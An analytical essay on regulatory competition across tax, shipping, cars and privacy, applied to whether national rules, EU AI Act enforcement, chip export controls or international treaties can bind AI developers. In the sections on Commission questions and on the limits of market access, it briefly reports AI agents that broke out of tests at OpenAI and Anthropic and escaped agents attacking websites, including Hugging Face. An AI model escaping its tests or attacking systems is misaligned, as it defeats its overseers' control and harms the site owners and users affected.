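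Governments did lower their corporate tax rates. The global average fell by more than half between 1985 and 2018, and Tørsløv and colleagues argue in a 2018 column that profit shifting was a key driver. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours lower taxes, objects that the research confuses ordinary competition between developed countries with tax evasion helped by rogue ones. It compares this to treating a New Yorker who moves to Florida like one who hides money in the Cayman Islands. Many governments removed deductions when they cut their rates, so their revenue from companies fell much less than the rates did.

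Governments responded with a global minimum tax of 15% on companies with annual revenues above €750 million. If such a company earns $100 million in a haven that otherwise charges no tax, the haven can now collect $15 million, leaving aside an allowance for real staff and equipment. If the haven doesn't collect it, the parent company's country can. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can share the amount.

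A tax haven that doesn't adopt the OECD's top-up tax therefore leaves the revenue to other countries. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier fears that companies would leave (Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). More than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

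The United States has since obtained an exemption from part of the system. The exemption is part of a package that the 147 countries and territories in the negotiations agreed to in January 2026, according to *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that hosts the talks. According to EY (2026), American companies no longer face the two rules that let other countries collect tax that a haven does not, because they are already subject to an American minimum tax. They must still pay any minimum tax that the haven charges. FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, says that only the United States qualifies so far and that other countries can apply in 2027 and 2028.

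The exemption for American companies weakens the penalty for countries without their own minimum tax. A haven among them can again offer American companies a lower rate than other countries do, though not below the American minimum. American companies also shifted the most profit. Speck asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead of low rates. The system has raised the minimum tax that most large companies pay, but the United States, its largest participant, got separate terms within a few years.

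### Ships

A shipowner in Greece can register a tanker in Liberia, hire a crew from the Philippines and carry oil to France. The country of registration is responsible for the ship's safety and for working conditions on board. Registration is quick and inexpensive, and owners have long used "flags of convenience", which are registers open to foreigners that offer low taxes and, in some cases, weak supervision. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's cargo capacity.

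When firms can choose their regulator, the damage they cause often falls outside the country that regulates them. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker whose owner paid Liberia to register it, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil onto the French coast.

European governments responded by inspecting the ships that came to their ports. In 1982 fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, and each agreed to inspect a quarter of visiting foreign ships. Inspectors apply international safety standards even to ships from countries that never accepted them, so registering in one of those countries doesn't exempt a ship. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. The group also publishes a ranking of flags, and when a country's ships often fail inspection, other ships under its flag are inspected more often.

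In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff followed ships that Swedish authorities had inspected between 1996 and 2001. Inspectors found roughly 60% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. Part of the drop may have happened anyway, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection is likely to be in better condition at the next. The study also measured faults rather than accidents.

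Owners can still choose a weak flag, but an unsafe ship risks detention if it enters a European port. Port inspections have much less effect on ships that stay away. The "shadow fleet" of old tankers that carries sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil mostly avoids the ports where inspectors would stop it, and some of these tankers sail past European coasts under false flags.

### Where strict rules spread

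The political scientist David Vogel described in *Trading Up* (1995) how strict rules in a large market can also raise standards elsewhere, which he called the California effect. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Its market was too large for carmakers to ignore, and once they had designed cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to roughly California's level, and California then tightened its own again. German carmakers, which exported to the United States, also supported stricter European limits because they already knew how to meet them.

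The effect depended on California's limits applying to cars sold in the state, wherever they were made. A limit on smoke from Californian factories would have given a Japanese carmaker no reason to change. Researchers still dispute how common the effect is, and the evidence for it comes from a few industries.

California also needed federal permission to set its own limits. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled that permission for the state's newest car rules, and California sued. A large market can set standards for foreign firms only if a higher level of government lets it.

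Privacy law is the closest digital example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. It allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues, tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR took effect and six months after. When someone opens a web page, the page often contacts other companies that supply advertising or count visitors, and these companies may collect personal data. Websites substantially reduced these contacts, including those the GDPR didn't cover. Those websites may have changed because they use the same software for all their visitors, or because their suppliers changed their products for everyone.

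The change had drawbacks. All the suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps halved. Some of the lost apps may have made money by misusing data, but probably not all of them did. Firms that couldn't afford to comply left the market, while the larger ones stayed and changed their practices.

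Companies could still choose their data protection regulator within the EU by choosing where to put their European headquarters, because the authority in that country takes the lead on cross-border cases. Google, Meta and many other American companies have theirs in Ireland. Critics accused the Irish authority of being slow and lenient. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, but only after a board of all the national authorities had overruled its view that no fine was necessary. The EU's shared data protection law reduced the benefit of choosing Ireland, but enforcing that law evenly required a body above the national regulators.

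### What decided the direction

| Case | Cost of moving | Cost of complying | Leverage over firms that move | Who bears the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Low | Low | None for a state; strong for Congress, through stock exchanges | Shareholders | Firms moved, with little measurable effect on value |
| Factories | High for most heavy polluters | About 1% of material costs | Weak, since the goods could still enter | Mostly people nearby | Some trade shifted, but rules tightened |
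| Banks | Low for money, higher for branches | Lower returns | Moderate, through home supervisors | Depositors and taxpayers, sometimes abroad | Money moved, but most rules tightened |
| Corporate tax | Very low | A large share of profit | Weak before the minimum tax | Other countries' treasuries | Tax rates fell by more than half |
| Ships | Low | Repairs, equipment and crew | Strong, through ports | Crews and coastal countries | Owners moved, then inspections limited the gain |
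| Cars | Of no use | A modest part of the price | Strong | Mostly local residents | Strict rules spread |
| Online privacy | Of no use | High for small firms | Strong | Users | Practice changed abroad, and some firms left |

The cost of moving explains much of what happened. Governments cut tax rates most clearly where companies could move profits on paper, while heavy industry mostly stayed where it was. But governments didn't always race to the bottom when moving was cheap. Most countries tightened their banking rules while money was leaving.

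The cost of complying with a regulation matters less than people often assume, because a firm's decision to move also depends on the cost of moving. A small compliance cost can drive away a firm that can move almost for free, but even a large one may not make it worthwhile to move a steel mill. The results for American factories are consistent with this.

Controlling market access did the most to reverse the race to the bottom. French port inspectors, Congress and European privacy regulators stopped relying on where a company was based and instead regulated access to something firms wanted, such as a berth, a stock listing or customers. In AI terms, they replaced a development rule with a market rule.

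A government has less reason to act when the harm falls on foreigners, as in the two-state game. Liberia could ignore oil on French beaches, and Bermuda could ignore the tax that Germany lost. But the harm also gave the victims a reason to act, and they succeeded once they controlled something the firms needed.

Governments can also compete without changing their laws. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that countries compete for investment more by enforcing labour laws weakly than by weakening the laws themselves, especially outside the OECD. The number of laws a country passes is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is. The same may be true of AI laws, many of which rely on a few officials to examine developers' reports about themselves.

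### How AI development compares

An established AI laboratory, like a paper mill, is more expensive to move to another country than a patent is. Its training runs are easier to move abroad, and published model weights cross borders at even lower cost than shifted profits.

The banking results suggest that few countries could become havens for whole AI laboratories. Banks preferred places with both light rules and reliable courts, and a frontier developer would also need chips, power and investors who trust the legal system. Unlike Singapore, most countries with weak AI rules don't have much of this.

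Most current AI laws, such as those that require developers to publish a safety plan, cost little to comply with. A rule that made developers wait months for approval would be expensive, and could cost them far more than the pollution rules cost most manufacturers.

A large market has strong leverage over an AI company that sells subscriptions, as it does over a carmaker or a website. It has little leverage over a company that gives its model weights away, whose position is closer to that of a tanker owner whose ship never visits a European port.

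The harms are similarly divided between local and foreign. Bad medical advice from a chatbot mostly does harm locally, but a model that helps criminals attack foreign hospitals does harm abroad, much as the *Amoco Cadiz* spill did. The record of other industries gives good reason to expect rules to hold or even spread for closed models whose harms are mostly local. The outlook is much worse for open-weight models whose harms fall abroad, because they can move as easily as shifted profits and regulators have less leverage over them than in any of the other cases.

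The comparison fails in at least three ways. First, the studies measure averages across many firms, which may not be what matters for AI. If stricter rules send 10% of a polluting industry abroad, the other 90% still pollutes less. But everyone can get a dangerous model even if only one developer in ten publishes one.

Another difference is how much time governments have to respond. Shipowners used flags of convenience for about half a century before the Paris agreement, and corporate tax rates fell for more than thirty years before the minimum tax. Governments could learn from oil spills and banking crises because the damage, though severe, was limited and mostly repairable. They may have much less time to learn about a new AI capability, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months.

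The last difference makes AI easier to regulate. A small number of developers, mostly in two countries, build frontier AI, and they depend on chips from an even smaller number of factories. By contrast, thousands of companies could shift their profits, and no country could deny steel to every careless shipowner. The United States and China can therefore put pressure on AI developers in ways that no government could on shipowners.

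## Can one country or bloc bind foreign developers without a treaty?

A government can put pressure on AI developers outside its territory by denying them access to its customers or to something they need, such as chips. This is the main objection to the claim that only coordinated rules can bind developers. Similarly, French port inspectors could detain a Liberian ship in a French port even though they couldn't rewrite Liberian shipping law. The European Union is trying to use access to its customers as leverage, while the United States has mostly used its control of supply.

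### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes regulation as a game in which a government and a company take turns. The government first decides whether to regulate a new technology. If it does, it usually starts with a rule for activity inside its borders, where its own officials and police can enforce it most cheaply.

The company then either complies or evades the rules, which here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first one. Evasion is hard with cars, which customs officers can stop at the border, and much easier with digital services. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where the copyright doctrine of fair use protected it. Europeans could search the results, but European copyright law did not cover the copying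 because it happened outside Europe.

If companies evade a rule, the government can tolerate the evasion, spend more on enforcement, or extend the law to conduct abroad. A US court once ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI access to emails stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies based in the United States to hand over data to investigators with a warrant, wherever the companies store it. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad also responds to evasion by extending the law to conduct abroad.

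A company can also leave the market if compliance costs too much and evasion wouldn't work. The game therefore ends with no rule, compliant products, a mix of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because firms expect governments to extend their laws. A company saves nothing by moving if it expects the law to apply anyway, which would help explain why no frontier developer is known to have moved to avoid a safety rule.

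The international version of the game adds other governments that companies can bargain with. A country with light rules gains jobs and exports from the firms that move there, while other countries bear much of the harm. The article's example is Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies and led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to offer similar terms. The game can have four results, depending on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

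| Result | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonised rules | Conflicting rules are costly, and governments can settle their differences | Reviews of international mergers |
| One government's rules everywhere (the Brussels effect) | Companies gain a lot from a single product, and other governments don't insist on laxer rules | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
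| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with some cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries, mainly because governments see leadership in AI as a matter of national security and may accept worse models at home to stay ahead of rivals. Fragmentation also does less damage to AI than to social media. A French chatbot user loses little if Brazilians use a different chatbot, whereas a social network is less useful if it can't connect people in the two countries. But models are expensive to build, so developers want large markets and have a reason to lobby for common rules.

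Recent diplomacy fits the forecast. In autumn 2026 France, which held the G7 presidency, asked the other members to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a joint statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026).

The article was less accurate in expecting the chip shortage to ease and high-quality data to become the main bottleneck. A lack of chips still held back Chinese developers in late 2026, so the United States kept a source of pressure that would have weakened if the shortage had eased.

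National law may still bind foreign developers even if the forecast of fragmentation is right. China keeps strict control over foreign AI systems, as Lancieri and colleagues note elsewhere, and it needs no treaty to do so. Each government might likewise bind everyone who sells in its territory. Fragmentation would mainly make it harder for one good law to spread to other countries.

### Which foreign developers the EU's AI Act covers

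As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, which the Act's introductory text says is "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". If a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a contractor in India that scores them with AI, the Act can cover the contractor's system even though nobody sold it in Europe.

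Companies can still look for gaps in EU law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a firm might put a person between the AI system and the final decision, then argue that the output used in Europe came from a human. Training abroad may be another gap. A developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. A company that trains on European novels in Virginia might owe the novelists nothing under European law, as with Google's book scanning.

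The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission gained the power to punish violations on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its developer, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

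The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A foreign company that gives its weights away could also be fined up to €15 million, but it may have no assets in Europe from which the Commission could collect.

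The Commission can also put pressure on the companies that connect a foreign developer with its customers. The new ban on AI-made intimate images carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but the maker of a banned app may have no office in Europe. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were stopping these apps from spreading through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If Apple and Google remove an app from their stores, its maker loses most of its European iPhone and Android customers, whether or not it responds to the Commission.

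### The Commission's first questions to developers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office expected developers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed a voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler's firm represents such developers, so he has seen the process from their side.

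About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty received questions on copyright. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that all the leading companies asked about safety had replied.

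The Commission has had more trouble with the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and used its formal powers, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, even though companies must report serious incidents (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

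Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Courts haven't ruled on this reading. If they reject it, the Commission will have little authority over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

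By late November the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Large foreign developers have so far been willing to answer the EU's questions, but it isn't yet clear whether they would change a profitable model because the Commission told them to.

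### Would the EU's rules spread beyond Europe?

A developer could obey the Act in Europe and sell a product made with less care everywhere else. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", set out the conditions under which companies follow EU rules worldwide. The EU must have a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Demand must be inelastic, meaning it doesn't shrink much in response to the rules, and making different versions of the product must be costly.

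Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, reworked these conditions and applied them to a draft of the AI Act. In their account, a company decides whether to stay in Europe and whether to sell one version or two. Suppose it earns a profit *P* in Europe and would pay *K* to comply there. A separate version for the rest of the world would cost it *D*, while selling the European version everywhere would cost it *G* in lost business elsewhere. It stays in Europe if

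*P* > *K* + min(*D*, *G*),

and it sells the European version everywhere if *G* < *D*.

For example, suppose a developer earns €500 million a year in Europe and pays €100 million to comply. If maintaining a second version costs €80 million and selling the European version everywhere loses only €30 million, the developer will sell the European version everywhere. If the rule disables a popular feature and that loss rises to €300 million, it will maintain two versions. If compliance also rises to €450 million, it will leave Europe.

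Siegmann and Anderljung expected the size of the EU market to keep multinational companies there. That still seems right for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the code of practice. It is less true of developers that give their weights away. Tencent, for instance, excluded the EU from a model's licence. Small countries have less leverage than the EU. A country whose customers bring a developer €5 million a year can't make it spend €100 million on compliance.

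The study also expected the EU's rules to be the strictest, and they are still stricter than federal law in the United States. It predicted that companies would apply the EU's requirements for risk management and record-keeping worldwide in products such as medical devices and systems for managing workers. These were the rules it rated most likely to spread, but they have been delayed, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right.

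The EU's capacity to enforce the Act looks weaker than the study assumed. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Virkkunen says advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate. According to the open letter, the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. If officials can't check these declarations, a developer could use one safety report worldwide and change very little about its models.

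Demand for AI seems fairly inelastic, because few people would move abroad to use a different chatbot. Supply is more flexible, since a developer can hold a product back from a market, but figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI imply that nearly nine in ten releases reach the EU at the same time as the US.

The cost of separate versions depends on what the rule requires. If a rule requires a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine, a developer can easily add it only to the European version. If a rule affects training data, the developer may have to train two models to offer separate versions, so it has a strong reason to sell one version everywhere. Testing before release should also spread easily, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe can use the results in every other country. I therefore expect the Act to have more influence abroad on how companies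 test and document frontier models than on the features they offer.

Companies also pass the EU's requirements on to their suppliers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, describes how customer contracts, audits and procurement conditions can affect firms that the Act doesn't clearly cover. An African software company might have to document its system because a German client insists on it.

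Foreign governments may copy the Act too. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this more likely in China than in the US federal government, since China had borrowed from EU laws before. But they warned that a country that passes a similar law may be responding to the same problem rather than copying the EU. Copying a law may achieve little. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 law on liability for defective products, although that law had led to little litigation in the EU.

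*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that admirers of the Brussels effect mistake compliance with European rules for approval of them. A company may follow those rules everywhere only because that is cheaper, and people outside Europe have no vote on them. If their governments resent this enough to pass conflicting rules, companies will have to make separate versions of their products.

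### Products withheld from Europe

Meta and Apple have both held AI products back from Europe. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would delay its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main complaint was about data protection law. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models hadn't begun by then, so these cases provide little evidence of how the Act affects the supply of AI products in the EU.

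Whether a withdrawal counts as a success depends on the rule's purpose. If an app that makes fake nude images leaves Europe, the ban has worked. If a developer withholds a useful medical assistant from Europe to avoid testing it, Europeans avoid the risk but lose the benefit, which is at best a partial success. If the rule was meant to stop foreign criminals from using a model against Europeans, withdrawal is a failure because the criminals still have the model.

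Withdrawal is still evidence against the claim that developers escape national rules, because a company that leaves a country loses its customers there, whereas a company that evaded the rules would keep them. But losing a popular product may tempt a government to weaken its rule, so withdrawal could contribute to a race to the bottom among governments.

Dependence on a product also makes the threat of a ban less credible. If European hospitals used an American model to find flaws in their software, removing it from the market would leave them less protected. The developer would know this and might reasonably expect a fine instead. The Commission may therefore find its strongest power, removal from the market, very hard to use against the models Europe depends on most.

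### Chips and access to models

A government that controls something developers need can pressure even those that don't sell to its residents. The best example is the US restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The first controls limited both a chip's computing performance and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made less capable versions for China, such as the H800, and later controls concentrated on computing performance (International Center for Law & Economics, 2025). As in the game, the company adapted its product to the rule and the government then changed the rule.

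The controls work because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, and American rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They also cite an estimate that the cost of the most advanced AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which makes it hard for other countries to build their own systems.

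In principle, the United States could use this position to enforce safety standards abroad. It could license chips only to data centres whose customers test their models, and a foreign developer that needed those chips would have to run the tests. So far it has mostly used the controls to hold China back. If a Chinese developer can't buy the chips whatever it does, it has no reason to follow an American safety rule. To influence how developers behave, the government would have to offer chips to those that comply.

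Export controls on chips also become less effective as they are used. Chips already sold keep working, Chinese companies spent more than a year training models on chips rented in other countries, and the controls give those companies a reason to develop their own chips. The United States also needs help from a few other governments, such as those of Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Getting that help takes some coordination, but far less than a global treaty would.

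In June 2026, US government limits on foreign access to finished models led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. The limits applied even to foreigners living in the United States, and the government reportedly imposed them because the models were skilled at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, by Anthropic's account, a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

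The shutdown resembles the Brussels effect because a company applied one government's rule worldwide when it couldn't easily offer two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they expected American law to be less strict than European law, but the June order didn't depend on new legislation.

The episode is weak evidence that the United States can bind foreign developers. The order bound an American company and its users, and the Commerce Department couldn't have switched off a Chinese model in the same way. The order may even have reduced American influence by giving European companies a reason to prefer open-weight models.

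### What market access and supply controls can't do

Neither kind of pressure works well on a model that a state trains and uses only at home. If the Chinese military trained a model on Chinese chips and never sold it, the EU would have no product to ban and the United States would have no chip shipments to stop. If the project needed American chips, export controls could slow it down but wouldn't make it safer.

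Companies also use powerful models internally before selling them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned public release, so a European product law might never have applied to it. The Commission still has some influence over OpenAI because the company sells other products in Europe. The Commission would have none over a laboratory that kept all its models for its own research and had no European customers, even if one of those models attacked a European company.

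An AI model can also cause harm in a country where its developer sells nothing. In 2026, escaped agents attacked websites in Europe, Australia and the United States, according to Punto Informatico. The victims' governments could pressure the developers only to the extent that those companies had customers or assets in their countries. A developer with no European business could cause as much harm in Europe as OpenAI, but would have much less to lose there.

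Virkkunen similarly argues for international rules on the grounds that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur. On 1 December several EU ministers called for stronger international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate an agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The ministers may also have wanted more say over American and Chinese companies. Europe has few leading developers, so a global agreement would give its governments more influence over those companies than they have as customers.

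## Would internationally coordinated rules bind developers where national rules do not?

The EU can do little about a developer that sells nothing in Europe, but an international agreement could commit the developer's own government to regulate it. Most such agreements would not bind developers directly. Governments would promise each other to pass and enforce certain laws, and developers would still answer to a national regulator, which might be strict or lax.

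*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a count of 47 proposals for international AI institutions. The table compares three kinds of agreement.

| | Certifying countries | A US-China halt | A club of like-minded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | A few states with large markets or control of chips |
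| What developers must do | Meet minimum safety standards | Train nothing above a fixed size | Meet the club's minimum rules |
| How members check | Auditors assess each government's oversight | Inspectors watch chips and training runs | Members rely on each other's regulators |
| What happens to a holdout | It loses trade in AI products, and perhaps chips | It loses chips, then faces sanctions and possibly force | Its developers must follow the rules to sell to members |

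### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards and apply them to their own developers, and the organisation would audit whether they did so properly. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

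The proposal is modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet ICAO standards. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet those standards. A country that neglects air safety can therefore lose valuable routes, although nobody has forced it to change its laws.

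Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin and admit others later, so no particular country has to join at the start. They also suggest making the import ban a condition of certification. If France kept buying from an uncertified country, it would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. International penalties usually fail because each state leaves the cost of imposing them to others, but under this rule states would have to coordinate to avoid imposing them.

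National regulators would deal with the laboratories, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Countries that couldn't afford a regulator could borrow the organisation's inspectors.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had not achieved their intended effects but that those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This supports Trager and colleagues' design, but AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A brake designed with an uncertified model looks like any other brake, so customs officers would need records that followed the product from its designer to the buyer. The timber trade keeps such records for sustainably harvested wood, but a manufacturer could easily omit the use of an AI model from its records.

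The penalty is also least credible against the countries that matter most. If China failed its audit, members would have to ban all goods with Chinese AI anywhere in their supply chains, and that might soon mean banning much of what they import. Large states tend to get special terms, as the United States did under the global minimum tax. The proposal also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect progress to be slower and harder.

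### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, offer a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, so their treaty would stop the most advanced AI development instead of setting standards for it.

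The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

Within 120 days, governments must declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspectors. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would be too slow for a forbidden run, because it would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

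That margin disappears if algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that members could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

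The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to persuade nearly every other state to join.

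Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that did not join. If that country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members promise not to treat such an attack on themselves as aggression, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise. Few governments would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

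The draft also requires the whole council to agree before inspectors may visit a suspected secret site, a weakness that would let either of its two main parties, China and the United States, block visits to its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its spies, whistleblowers, and the other's fear that the treaty would collapse.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign the treaty, and propose starting with smaller steps. The treaty also does little about model weights already public. It could stop large-scale retraining, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the limit allows.

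### A club of like-minded states

A club of countries can agree on common rules without including every country or halting AI development. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI cooperation mainly within blocs of friendly countries, and France's proposal for a G7 testing group was a modest attempt at this. Members might agree, for example, that every frontier model must pass the same safety tests before sale, and accept the results of each other's tests.

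International bodies already run similar arrangements. Trager and colleagues describe the International Electrotechnical Commission's system for testing electrical products, in which testing bodies review each other's work and countries may not repeat a test that another member has carried out.

Countries that adopt the same rule can bind foreign developers that would leave any one of them rather than comply. Suppose a developer earns €40 million a year in each of five countries, and following a safety rule costs it €100 million a year, no matter how many of them require it. If one country adopts the rule, the developer would rather leave than comply. If all five adopt it, leaving would lose the developer €200 million a year, so it complies. This is a strong case for coordination among middle-sized countries, and it doesn't require the developer's home government to join. A jurisdiction with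 a market as large as the EU's can often get the same result alone.

The developer's home state faces no penalty for staying outside the club of countries that coordinate their rules, and the club has little leverage over a company that releases its model weights for free. If the United States were a member, the club could restrict access to chips as well as to customers.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a larger agreement, in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute but some weaker states stay out. He assumes that members can't switch off each other's AI infrastructure, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

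Members would also want to be able to leave if a holdout caught up. Finke recommends letting them leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A longer wait might let the holdout get ahead. But a member could also use this clause to restart training soon after a rival's announcement, even if the rival had little chance of success. One holdout could therefore end the agreement for everyone even if it attracted no developers.

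### How many holdouts can an agreement survive?

Suppose *N* states each have one unit of AI industry, and *k* of them refuse to sign. A share *m* of the members' industry moves to the holdouts, which divide it equally, so each gains *m*(*N* − *k*)/*k*. Members respond by cutting off trade. If trade with all *N* states is worth *T* to a holdout, it loses *T*(*N* − *k*)/*N*. The gain is larger than the loss when

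*k* < *mN* / *T*.

With 50 states, a fifth of the industry able to move, and trade worth 2 units, up to four countries do better outside. A single holdout does best of all, because it attracts 9.8 units and shares them with nobody. To leave no profitable holdouts, trade would have to be worth more than 10 units, or ten times a typical country's AI industry. (The formula ignores the harm a holdout suffers from its own lax rules and the developers it would lose by joining.)

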